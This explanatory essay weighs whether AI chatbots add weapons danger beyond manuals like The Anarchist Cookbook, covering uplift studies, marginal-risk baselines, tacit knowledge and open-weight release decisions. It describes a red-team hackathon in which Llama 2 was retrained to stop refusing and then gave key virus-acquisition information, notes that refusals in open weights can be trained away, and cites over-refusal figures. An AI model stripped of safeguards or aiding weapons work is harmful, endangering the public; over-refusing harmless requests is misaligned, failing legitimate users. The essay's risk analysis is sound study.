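# AI chatbots and underground weapons manuals: what the comparison says about real danger

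## What is being compared

People who doubt that AI chatbots make weapons easier to build often compare them to *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 handbook on explosives, drugs and sabotage. They argue that dangerous instructions have been public for decades, first in bookshops and libraries and then online. Millions of people could read them, but few readers built anything. In their view, a chatbot that repeats the same instructions therefore adds little to the existing danger.

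People make the argument in politics as well as in internet forums. At a private meeting with US lawmakers, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, warned that Meta's freely downloadable AI model could help people make biological weapons. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by finding the same information with a Google search, according to Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*. That account summarizes a Politico story and doesn't show how closely the search results matched the model's answer. Pearl (2026) made a similar argument in the press, in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, judging that "reliable books" are probably more dangerous than AI models for now.

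A chatbot can add a lot even when the information it provides is not new. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, published tests in November 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*) in which four widely used chatbots took information that "wasn't new" and assembled it into viable attack plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

### The manual and the chatbot

An underground manual is a handbook on improvised weapons that its makers sell or share with the general public, in print or online. The best-known example is *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which covers drugs, booby traps, sabotage, hand-to-hand combat and explosives. William Powell compiled it at 19 in the New York City Public Library from declassified military documents, Army field guides, insurrectionist pamphlets and survivalist guidebooks, according to *William Powell, author of counterculture manifesto ‘The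 Anarchist Cookbook’, dies at 66* (Los Angeles Times, 2017). It had reportedly sold more than 2 million copies and was still in print in 2017, long after Powell had renounced it (Bangor Daily News, 2017). Powell told readers that almost all the recipes were dangerous, "especially to the individual who plays around with them" (quoted by the public radio station KAWC). *The legacy of William Powell and The Anarchist Cookbook*, an essay by a scholar of such "mayhem manuals" published by Oxford University Press, says that nothing in the book was new, that its instructions were unreliable, and that "only a handful out of millions of readers" ever try to use instructions of this kind, almost never with success. That estimate is the scholar's impression of the genre rather than a count.

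Powell's contribution was to collect pages that a determined reader could have found in the same library. His book saved that reader the search. Much of the dispute about chatbots concerns the same kind of collecting, done faster and separately for each user.

A chatbot is a program that replies to what a user types, using a language model trained on very large amounts of text. Unlike a printed manual, it can answer follow-up questions, explain a step again in simpler words, and fit its answer to what the user has already described. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, that such systems let novices (people with little or no training in the field) find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches alone. Some systems can also give tailored advice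 in real time over video and audio.

Chatbots also make mistakes, and they state wrong answers as fluently as right ones. The firm Forum AI tested four leading chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Error rates vary widely by subject, so this figure can't be applied to chemistry or biology.

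Most chatbots also have safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help. Library books have no equivalent. Bengio and colleagues describe these safeguards as improved but still imperfect. They are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot monitor how people use the copies or take them back.

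### From instructions to harm

Instructions lead to an attack only if five conditions are met. Someone must want to do harm, and want it enough to act. The instructions must be correct. The attacker must have the skill to follow them and the necessary materials and equipment, and must finish before anyone, such as a supplier, a relative or the police, catches them.

Skill is the hardest of these to define because knowledge comes in two forms. Explicit knowledge is what a writer can put on the page and a reader can follow, such as a quantity or an order of steps. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people gain by doing or by watching others and that is hard to write down, such as how dough should feel before it goes into the oven or what a failing engine sounds like. An underground manual can contain a good deal of explicit knowledge, but a reader who lacks the tacit knowledge may still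 be unable to carry out its instructions.

Intent settles how many people try. For each person who does try, the chance of success is roughly the product of the other four chances. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that among people who try to build some weapon, half find correct information, a fifth of those have the skill, a fifth of those get the materials, and half of those avoid being caught. Then

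0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or 1%. Now give everyone perfect information. The first factor rises from 0.5 to 1, the result rises to 2%, and there it stops. However good the instructions become, they cannot lift the chance of success above the ceiling that skill, materials and detection set. If only one person in a thousand has the skill, perfect information moves the result from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. This is the sceptical argument in its arithmetical form: improving one link does little while another stays near zero. Some experts hold that this is the actual situation, at least for novices and the most dangerous weapons. Bengio and colleagues list the barriers that these experts have in mind as equipment, regulated materials and the execution of complex procedures.

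Multiplying the four probabilities gives only a rough estimate, for two reasons. First, the links are not independent. A person with real skill is also more likely to notice a wrong instruction and to know where laboratories buy their supplies, so multiplying the averages for a whole population understates the danger from its few capable members. Second, a single tool may affect several links at once. A better manual improves the information, but a tool that worked more like a teacher might also improve the user's skill and help with planning. If a chatbot made each of the four links a fifth more likely, the product would slightly more than double, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

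### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person achieves with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Those other tools are the *baseline*, and they usually include ordinary internet access. In an uplift study, one group gets the model, another gets only the baseline, and researchers compare how well they do on the same task. Because laws and treaties restrict work on real weapons, and publishing the results could be dangerous, researchers often set a harmless task that calls for similar procedures, so even a well-run study may not measure uplift on weapons work itself.

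*Marginal risk* applies the same idea to society as a whole. It is the danger that a technology adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around the term for judging open-weight models. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, assesses the existing risk and defences, and then asks what the model adds. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions. A model that supplies biological facts already on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues also suggested that access to information might not be a major barrier to biological attacks.

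Using the same framework, Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images made without consent, even though people had been making such images with Photoshop for years. The models let people with no training do easily what had once taken practice. This should make sceptics careful about assuming that a new tool adds no risk when the capability already existed. The parallel with weapons is incomplete, because an image model produces the finished image, while someone with a chatbot's instructions still has to find the materials and do the work.

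Few analyses on either side have made the comparison properly. Of seven studies of misuse that Kapoor and colleagues examined, six left parts of the analysis incomplete. Those studies could not establish on their own that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepted the principle that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, but reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with such baselines.

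The answer can depend on the baseline. One more chatbot may add almost nothing when several equally good ones already exist, even if chatbots as a class add a great deal to what search engines alone provided. The everyday argument compares the chatbot with a book from 1971, but a person without a chatbot today also has web search, videos and discussion forums. A chatbot could easily be more helpful than the *Cookbook* and still give no uplift over the internet. The manuals are useful to the sceptic mainly as historical evidence of what people did when instructions became easy to get.

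### Doubling a small number

In the invented example above, the success rate rose from 1% to 2%. It is accurate to say either that the chance of success doubled or that it rose by one percentage point, meaning one more success for every hundred people who try. The first description is a *risk ratio*, the success rate of one group divided by that of another, where 1 means no difference. The second is a plain difference. The two measures can rank changes in opposite orders. Compared with the example, a rise from 40% to 50% has a smaller risk ratio, only 1.25, but produces ten more successes per hundred attempts instead of one.

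When the skill link in the chain was set at one in a thousand, perfect information still doubled the chance of success, but the difference shrank to 1 in 20,000. A near-zero link makes the difference small without changing the ratio. Readers therefore can't tell how much a chatbot that "doubled" success added to the danger unless they also know the original chance of success.

Neither number gives the expected harm, which also depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does. The table compares two hypothetical weapons, both with a risk ratio of 2.

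| Invented figures | Crude weapon | Mass-casualty weapon |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without a chatbot | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with a chatbot | 2% | 0.02% |
| Extra successes to expect | 10 | 0.001 |
| Casualties per success | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Extra casualties to expect | 20 | 1,000 |

On these figures, the mass-casualty weapon accounts for far more of the added danger, although it is very likely that nobody will ever succeed with it. Its estimate is also the least certain. A trial with a few dozen volunteers cannot measure a chance of one in ten thousand, and if that figure is off by a factor of ten, so is the total.

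The number of people who try is also uncertain, and a chatbot could change it. If a hundred people try and each has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one. If the ease of asking a chatbot leads another hundred to try with the same chance, the expected number is two, though no individual has become more capable. An uplift study would miss this effect because the researchers recruit the participants and assign the task. Total readership or use is weak evidence of how many people will try. The *Cookbook* sold some 2 million copies, and Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026, but nearly all of those users want help with something else. Pearl's figure of "hundreds" of ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons is probably closer to the number who might try, though some of them were surely only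 curious.

Repeated attempts also increase the danger. Somebody who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 2% chance, the total is about 18%. This assumes that the person survives the failures and avoids arrest, which is a large assumption with explosives or poisons.

### Where people disagree

People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about the numbers to put into it, including how much harm the manuals did. Obituaries of Powell tied the *Cookbook* to several notorious attacks, but the Oxford University Press essay rejects that link. The sceptical argument is only as strong as the claim that the manuals did little harm.

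People also disagree about how errors affect the danger. A wrong instruction can make an attempt fail or injure the person who follows it, so an unreliable manual may protect the public by accident. Chatbots' mistakes may do the same, depending on how often they occur in the steps that matter and whether a user can discover them by asking again.

The comparison also depends on how tacit knowledge is learned. A chatbot, however fluent, has the same limit as a book if people can learn such knowledge only in person from someone who has it. But if patient question and answer can convey even part of it, a chatbot could teach more than a book, and the manuals' record becomes a poor guide to the danger.

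The last dispute, which Bengio and colleagues report is continuing, is over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make people with expertise more efficient or enable novices who have almost none. The chain supports both views. A novice has the most to learn but is also weak at every other link, so better information may be wasted. A trained scientist has the skill and perhaps the equipment to do more with a small improvement, but needs the help less and belongs to a much smaller group.

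## The case that a chatbot is another manual

Sceptics argue that a chatbot adds little danger, however alarming its answers look. They say that dangerous instructions are already public, and that a language model learned from public text, so its answers mostly rearrange what anyone could have read. They also say that would-be attackers lack skill, materials and the will to go through with an attack, which text can't supply.

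The claim that models only repeat public knowledge had official support early in the debate. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a biological weapon, because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. However, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had told Congress in 2023 that some steps towards such a weapon needed knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that models could already supply part of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". Anthropic did not publish the data behind that claim.

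The case depends mostly on the claim that the necessary skills and resources are scarce. Peppin and colleagues list equipment, materials and a deep understanding of wet-lab procedures among the "formidable barriers", and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Both sides can use that figure. One of its two sources is US Senate testimony by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who was warning how quickly the means to cause a pandemic could spread. Some laboratory scientists, including Jia, Bostock and Mak in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), also reject the idea that inexperience protects the public.

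If skill and materials are that scarce, the conclusion follows from the multiplication in the previous section, and the manuals' record makes it plausible.

### A test for added danger

In 2023 a writer using the name 1a3orn turned this reasoning into a test. The essay, *Propaganda or Science*, appeared on the forum LessWrong and set two conditions for banning powerful open-weight models over biological weapons. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that models provide, or will provide, "information that humans cannot also easily access through other means". The "blocker principle" requires evidence that lack of this information is a significant part of what holds attackers back. The essay gives the example of atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

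1a3orn then checked every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many of them led back to a single classroom exercise, in which three groups of students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. No group tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise could not show that the chatbots had added anything. The best remaining evidence was Anthropic's summary of more than 150 hours of testing by biosecurity experts. 1a3orn counted that as more than zero evidence but thought it a poor basis for law while nobody outside the company could see the results.

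By then, the team that ran the student exercise had published a second experiment, again without a search-engine group. They argued that it didn't matter whether the information was new, because models simplify hard material and save people from searching many pages. 1a3orn responded by imagining a world in which good internet search arrived only in 2020, and rewrote their paragraph with "Google search" in place of "LLMs". The new version reads just as well, yet hardly anyone would ban search engines because of it. This is a good argument against banning a tool just because it makes information more convenient to get, but it doesn't show that convenience adds no danger. Search engines may have added some too, which the public accepted because of everything else they do.

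The substitution test is also vague about how much inconvenience matters. 1a3orn excused a model if people could replace it "with only a little inconvenience". In the Government Accountability Office's tests, chatbots saved a great deal of time but supplied nothing new, so both people who doubt the danger and people who worry about it could cite the results.

Replying in the comments, one of the researchers conceded that a search-engine group would have made the study more rigorous, and that the paper did not establish a significant increase in risk from existing open models. The researcher still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a model works more like a cheap expert than a reference book. Other commenters pointed out that the policy paper asked developers to assess future models and withhold the weights if the risks outweighed the benefits, and had not called existing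 models too dangerous. The dispute was therefore partly about the burden of proof, with 1a3orn wanting evidence before any restriction and the commenters wanting caution before an irreversible release.

### Thin evidence, and how it has aged

Peppin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year later in a more academic form. Several worked at Cohere or Mistral, which build language models, and others worked at universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They asked whether researchers had a sound *threat model* (an account of how a particular kind of AI would lead to harm) and whether anyone had tested it properly.

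They found four published studies of chatbots and attack planning. One was the student exercise. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 both compared people using a model and the internet with people using the internet alone, and neither found a statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave too little detail for readers to judge whether the result was significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on three of the four studies. The paper's objection that has held up best is that all four covered only information and planning. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, and nobody had measured whether the earlier help changed the odds of completing those steps.

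A small study that finds no significant gain does not show that the gain is zero, and Peppin and colleagues did not claim that it does. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible. People who cite the paper as proof that chatbots are harmless leave this out.

Three of the paper's claims are now out of date. Later trials have found significant gains for novices on written biology tasks, so it is no longer true that controlled trials have found none. Researchers have also begun to study the gap between text and practice by following novices into a wet lab, where the gains were much less clear. The third outdated claim was that general-purpose models struggled to beat specialised ones, which led Peppin and colleagues to recommend concentrating on AI built for biology.

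The results in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) make that advice look weak. Reflection, an AI company, gave 13 open-weight models 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. A score of 31% beats the median expert biologist answering questions matched to their own field. Every model scored between 48% and 61%, and the highest scorer was Reflection's own Beam, a general model built mainly for coding, reasoning and working as an agent. The test did not include specialised biological tools, and answering questions is not laboratory work. But a regulator who watched only the specialised tools would now miss a good deal of expert-level knowledge.

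### The argument in a release decision

Reflection released Beam's weights in November 2026, and its safety case uses much of the sceptical argument. The company rated the model "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, which it defines as causing no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders and no material expansion of threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". For biology, Reflection judged Beam's contribution "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", and it described the model's chemical knowledge as being at the level of "general, publicly available science". In both decisions it also gave weight to practical barriers outside the model and the wide availability of similar capability.

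In a small trial that formed part of the evidence, twenty people with no background in science or technology had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam and ten only Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but a single participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model made novices materially more capable.

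The low scores suggest that participants got very little from either model in five hours with nothing else to consult. The trial cannot measure uplift in the usual sense, because no group used the internet, either alone or with a model. It also has little power to tell the two models apart, because nearly everyone scored zero.

Beam's rating is also narrower in scope than the popular argument, because Reflection asked only what Beam added when Kimi K3 and its rivals were already available. Comparing a chatbot with *The Anarchist Cookbook* raises the broader question of what chatbots have added to books and websites. A reader could accept every figure in the report and still think that chatbots as a class have made weapons much easier to build.

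### A baseline that rises with each release

An invented example illustrates the effect of the baseline. Suppose a certain kind of attacker has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone, 1.2% with the chatbots of 2023, 2% with the best open-weight model now available, and 2.1% with a new model awaiting release.

| Baseline for the new model | Chance at baseline | Chance with new model | Risk ratio |
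|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.10 |
| Chatbots of 2023 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.75 |
| Best open-weight model now available | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.05 |

Every row describes the same model, but a company can truthfully call the change small by reporting the bottom row, and a critic can truthfully say that the danger has doubled by reporting the top row.

The trouble grows when companies repeat the comparison. The AI company Thinking Machines defended its open-weight model Inkling on similar grounds. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that outside testers found nothing in the model that would add much to the danger from open-weight models people could already download. Reflection then judged Beam against several models, including Inkling. If each new release adds 5% to the danger left by the one before, 15 releases will slightly more than double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), even though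 no company will have reported more than a 5% change. Nobody can recall published weights, so the baseline is hard to lower once it rises.

AI policy researchers have repeatedly made this objection. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It warns that with a post-AI baseline "each individual model may appear incrementally safe" while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons between a developer's new open release and its last one as "a slippery slope". Even so, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety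 frameworks referred to competitors' models in some form. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the six. The researchers doubted that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* argues that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic isn't excused because another laboratory is equally careless. That is right about laboratories, but the analogy fits open-weight models badly. Two careless laboratories are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas an attacker who already has one capable model gains little from a second that does the same things. Existing models are a reasonable baseline for a single company asking what its own release will change.

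Even then, the comparison holds only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may misjudge a rival's model or its safeguards, that some risks grow with the number of users, and that two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a further problem, in which each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

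Judging whether chatbots resemble underground manuals requires a baseline of the world without chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this kind of fixed historical baseline as one of two approaches developers can take, and marginal risk as the other. A company could report both figures. To supply the missing comparison with a world without chatbots, Reflection's trial would have needed one more group of ten people, using only the internet.

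### Controlling materials instead of knowledge

If attackers are held back by a lack of skill, materials or will, effort should go where these can be controlled or noticed, through checks on who buys dangerous materials, security at the laboratories that hold them, and attention to people who show signs of wanting to do harm. CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that looking only at AI may draw attention away from existing gaps in biosecurity. This is the most secure part of the sceptical position because such controls work whether an attacker learned from a chatbot, a book or a university course, and people who think chatbots are dangerous can support them too.

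The disputed claim is that restricting knowledge does more harm than good. In an essay, 1a3orn argued that most questions that would help a weapon-maker are ordinary questions about biology. A model that refuses only openly malicious questions will still answer these, and one that refuses them too becomes useless to students and researchers. 1a3orn also argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit might outweigh even a hundred attacks like the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people.

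Commenters objected to that calculation for two reasons. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, while biosecurity specialists mainly worry about a pandemic, which could kill millions. And a model good enough at biology to speed up cancer cures would probably be good enough to help with pathogens, so an analyst who counts the future benefits must also count the future dangers.

Reflection's tests give some idea of how often safety measures block harmless requests. On one set of biological requests, Beam refused 65% of the high-risk ones and still answered 97% of the harmless ones, so a fairly narrow filter need not shut out many students. On the company's own broader test, which covered all subjects, it answered only 81.5% of harmless requests. One stage of training made Beam's safety-trained version about 8% better at refusing harmful requests and about 10% worse at answering harmless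 ones, though a later stage recovered much of the loss.

How much a restriction achieves depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own chatbot can check who its users are, refuse particular requests and notice someone who keeps asking about poisons, so it can watch for intent as no publisher of a manual could. If the weights are open, users can train the refusals away, which is why Thinking Machines writes that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". A developer who wants a lasting restriction must then leave the knowledge out of the model or keep the weights private, and both choices also limit legitimate research.

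## The case that a chatbot is closer to a teacher

People who think chatbots add real danger can grant that most of the facts are already public. Their argument is about what happens after a reader has the facts and something goes wrong. In pottery, for example, a beginner can follow a book carefully and still have pots crack in the kiln. The book may list half a dozen causes, but the beginner may not know enough to tell which one applies. A teacher asks how thick the base was and how long the clay dried, picks out the likely cause, suggests one change and asks next week how it went.

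A chatbot can do much of this cheaply, at any hour, and for as long as the project lasts. If most readers of *The Anarchist Cookbook* failed because nobody could tell them what they had done wrong, their failures are poor evidence of how people with a chatbot would do.

### What a conversation adds to a page

Comparing a chatbot to a teacher implies that it has five advantages over a book: it can find information, combine it, adapt it to the user, correct mistakes and encourage the user to continue. Search engines and online forums already offered some of these.

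A chatbot adds least when it finds information, because search engines have done that for decades. It mainly helps with this when people don't know what to search for. A beginner can describe a curved crack across the bottom of a pot, learn that potters call it an S-crack, and then use an ordinary search.

Combining information from several sources is a bigger gain. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the reader has to notice that two of them disagree or that a third assumes different equipment. Forum members sometimes combine sources into guides for each other, as Powell did for his readers, but a chatbot does it anew for every question.

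A guide for general readers can't adapt to one person's tools, budget and gaps in knowledge. Forum users can tailor their advice to that person, but only if someone who knows the subject replies. A chatbot does this immediately, and if it accepts live video, the user doesn't have to describe the problem in words.

A search engine helps least with correcting mistakes, because it has no record of what the user did. Forums have long helped people correct mistakes, often well, since the people answering have made the same ones themselves. But the questioner has to wait for a reply, and anyone asking about weapons has to explain the project to strangers who may ask why, refuse to help or call the police. A chatbot user doesn't have to tell any of those people, though the company that hosts the chatbot may know about the project. The chatbot also has to rely on the user's account alone, and a beginner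 may leave out the one detail that matters.

Encouragement is the hardest advantage to assess. Extremist forums already offer it, and they also offer company and a cause, which probably motivate people more than a chatbot's patience does. But a chatbot might persuade someone that a project is possible. One of the researchers who ran the 2023 experiment on open-weight models argued that a few hours of conversation with an unrestricted model could lead more people to attempt an attack, even if the attempt still took a lot of time and money.

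The case therefore rests mostly on a chatbot's ability to adapt and correct. A forum could provide both only if a knowledgeable stranger agreed to help with a weapon for weeks, and probably few would-be attackers have found one.

### The dispute over open weights

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues ran that experiment as a hackathon in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023). Participants posed as attackers and put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model. The version Meta had released mostly refused. The other, which the researchers had retrained to stop refusing, gave some participants nearly all the key information about obtaining a dangerous virus.

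A critic on a second forum pointed out that, according to the paper, participants lost a lot of time to facts the model had made up. When participants got stuck, the researchers questioned the model themselves to see whether it could have supplied the missing answer. The researchers also wrote that the model could take a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its wrong answers, which a novice could hardly do. The critic added that even complete instructions don't give a reader the ability to carry them out, and gave the example of how much experience children need before they can make scrambled eggs.

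A co-author of the paper replied that the information was indeed available on Google. The team worried that a future model might guide an unskilled person through the whole process without that person having to understand it.

This reply avoids 1a3orn's substitution test, because a textbook can replace the facts in a chatbot's answer but not help that depends on what the user has just done. It also makes the experiment nearly irrelevant, since the experiment tested an existing model, and only on finding and planning. In *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023), a colleague of the researchers, liked much of the paper but thought it was unclear which claim it was making. The authors said they would revise it to separate current models from future ones.

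An author also described the kind of help the team had in mind. As a newcomer to a biology laboratory, this researcher had mostly asked questions like which test would show whether an experiment had worked, and seldom how to hold the equipment. A senior graduate student usually answered, and a chatbot probably could too. The author asked confident sceptics whether they would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years.

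1a3orn replied that models might speed up laboratory work in a general way, as Excel did, and that making everyone's work 40% faster, including terrorists', would be reasonably good for the world. The challenge still has some force, because anyone who thinks a chatbot is a good biology tutor for students needs to explain why it would be useless to an attacker. One possible explanation is that students also have a laboratory, supervisors and classmates, and the chatbot only helps with what these don't cover.

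Another commenter, who had a degree in molecular biology, pointed out that a university course already teaches most of the practical skills. This commenter wasn't very worried about terrorists who lacked the commitment to take one.

### Skill and the wish to kill

A university course takes years, and impatient or unstable people are less likely to finish it. This kind of filter is central to Amodei's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Killing on a very large scale takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined character, and so has a lot to lose.

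Amodei names some exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. None of them used a contagious disease. Aum tried to make biological weapons but failed, even though one of its senior members had trained in virology.

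Amodei's fear is that AI will "break the correlation between ability and motive" by raising a "disturbed loner" to the level of a trained virologist. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the correlation matters. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 have the skill to make some dangerous weapon and 1,000 would like to kill on a huge scale. If the two traits were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be

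10,000 × (1,000 / 100,000,000) = 0.1.

If the wish is ten times rarer among skilled people, the number of people with both traits is 0.01. Now suppose a chatbot could bring one adult in a hundred up to the necessary skill, whatever their character. Skill would become about a hundred times as common, but the number of people with both traits would rise about a thousandfold, to about 10. A trial with ordinary volunteers could at best measure the hundredfold gain in skill. It would miss the further tenfold increase that comes from giving the skill to people who are more likely to have the wish.

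The help Amodei has in mind is close to the pottery teacher's. "My concern is not merely fixed or static knowledge," he writes. He expects models to guide a person of average ability through a complex process interactively, over weeks or months, much as tech support helps someone who doesn't understand computers to fix one. Amodei says Anthropic's filters are there to stop this kind of long, step-by-step advice on obscure stages of the work, so people who get a model to reveal a single forbidden fact haven't beaten them, even if they believe they have.

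Amodei also repeats his 2023 statement to Congress that some of the necessary knowledge was never on Google, and again gives outsiders no evidence they could check.

Evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated seems to contradict Amodei. He replies that successful attackers are a biased sample. If an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed will have it, even if few people in the population have both the ability and the motive. He predicts that once ability stops being an obstacle, less able people will start to attempt such attacks, as they already do with school shootings.

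The objection Amodei rates highest is that the people who could gain most from a chatbot's help may never use it. Violent individuals may dislike a weapon that could infect them, is hard to aim and doesn't fit their military fantasies. Most of them may also lack the patience for months of careful work. Amodei adds that mass murder seems to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. He still calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on" because motives can change, the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", and ideological terrorists are often willing to work for a long time.

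The point about patience is more damaging than he admits. The calculation above assumed that chatbots would help one adult in a hundred, regardless of character. If staying with a difficult project for months takes the same steadiness as finishing a degree, chatbots will mostly help steady people, and much of the old filter will remain. If only one in a hundred of those ten people persists, the expected number falls to 0.1, which is ten times the starting figure but far less than a thousand times.

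Amodei agrees with the sceptics that suppliers should have to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but he sees screening as a supplement to safeguards on models, not a replacement. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

### Putting skill into words

Amodei's argument works only if a model can pass on practical skill through conversation. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) tried to show that current models can already do much of this. They argue that safety tests understate the danger because the tests assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

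Brent and McKelvey began with Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011, and with past efforts to write down how scientists produce viruses in the laboratory. They used these examples to draw up a list of "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a language model can describe, from acquiring materials to carrying out procedures. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged their guidance accurate.

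*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, argues that what people call tacit knowledge is a collection of separate capabilities. It argues that a model may be able to put guidance on each of them into words, at which point the knowledge would no longer be tacit.

That is partly a matter of definition. Potters tell beginners to trim a pot when the clay is "leather-hard". The instruction is correct, but a beginner still has to learn by touch what leather-hard clay feels like. If the beginner says that the tool is dragging, a teacher can explain that the clay is too wet. So a person can describe a skill well enough to guide someone else's practice, but the learner still has to practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* claims only that AI systems can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge, which is a more limited claim than Brent and McKelvey's.

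The Breivik case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work without a teacher. He had no real scientific training, relied heavily on online sources, and had to choose between alternatives and deal with a series of unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that his chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. But he managed it years before chatbots existed, which suggests that someone equally persistent might gain little from one. His success also doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

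The evidence about the models has a different weakness. Brent and McKelvey held the conversations and judged the answers themselves, and did not watch anyone else use the models. People who know a subject can ask the right follow-up question and notice a bad reply, like the user in Gopal and colleagues' paper who could recognise wrong answers. The dialogues are evidence that models from 2024 could provide much of what an instructor would say. RAND goes further in its summary, concluding that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users", although the study had no such users.

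In the June 2025 version of the paper, Brent and McKelvey also criticised existing tests for overlooking how AI can help people who are already skilled. They called for better tests but thought it might already be too late for these to make much difference.

### Current models and expected ones

Chatbots now find, combine and adapt information. They can correct mistakes only if their advice is right, and the accuracy of their advice has been changing quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported that models from mid-2025 often gave novices wrong advice in a laboratory trial, and that 2026 models were more accurate.

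Amodei was forecasting when he wrote about a chatbot coaching an average person for months. He made a narrower claim about the models of the time. He thought that, without safeguards, they were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. A graduate engineer is already fairly disciplined. The argument about motive and ability depends on chatbots also being able to help disturbed loners, and Amodei offers no measurements for them.

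He gives one figure, from Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements, which suggested that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He does not give the starting rate.

Newer models have moved closer to the forecast. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, and it held both judgements "with some uncertainty".

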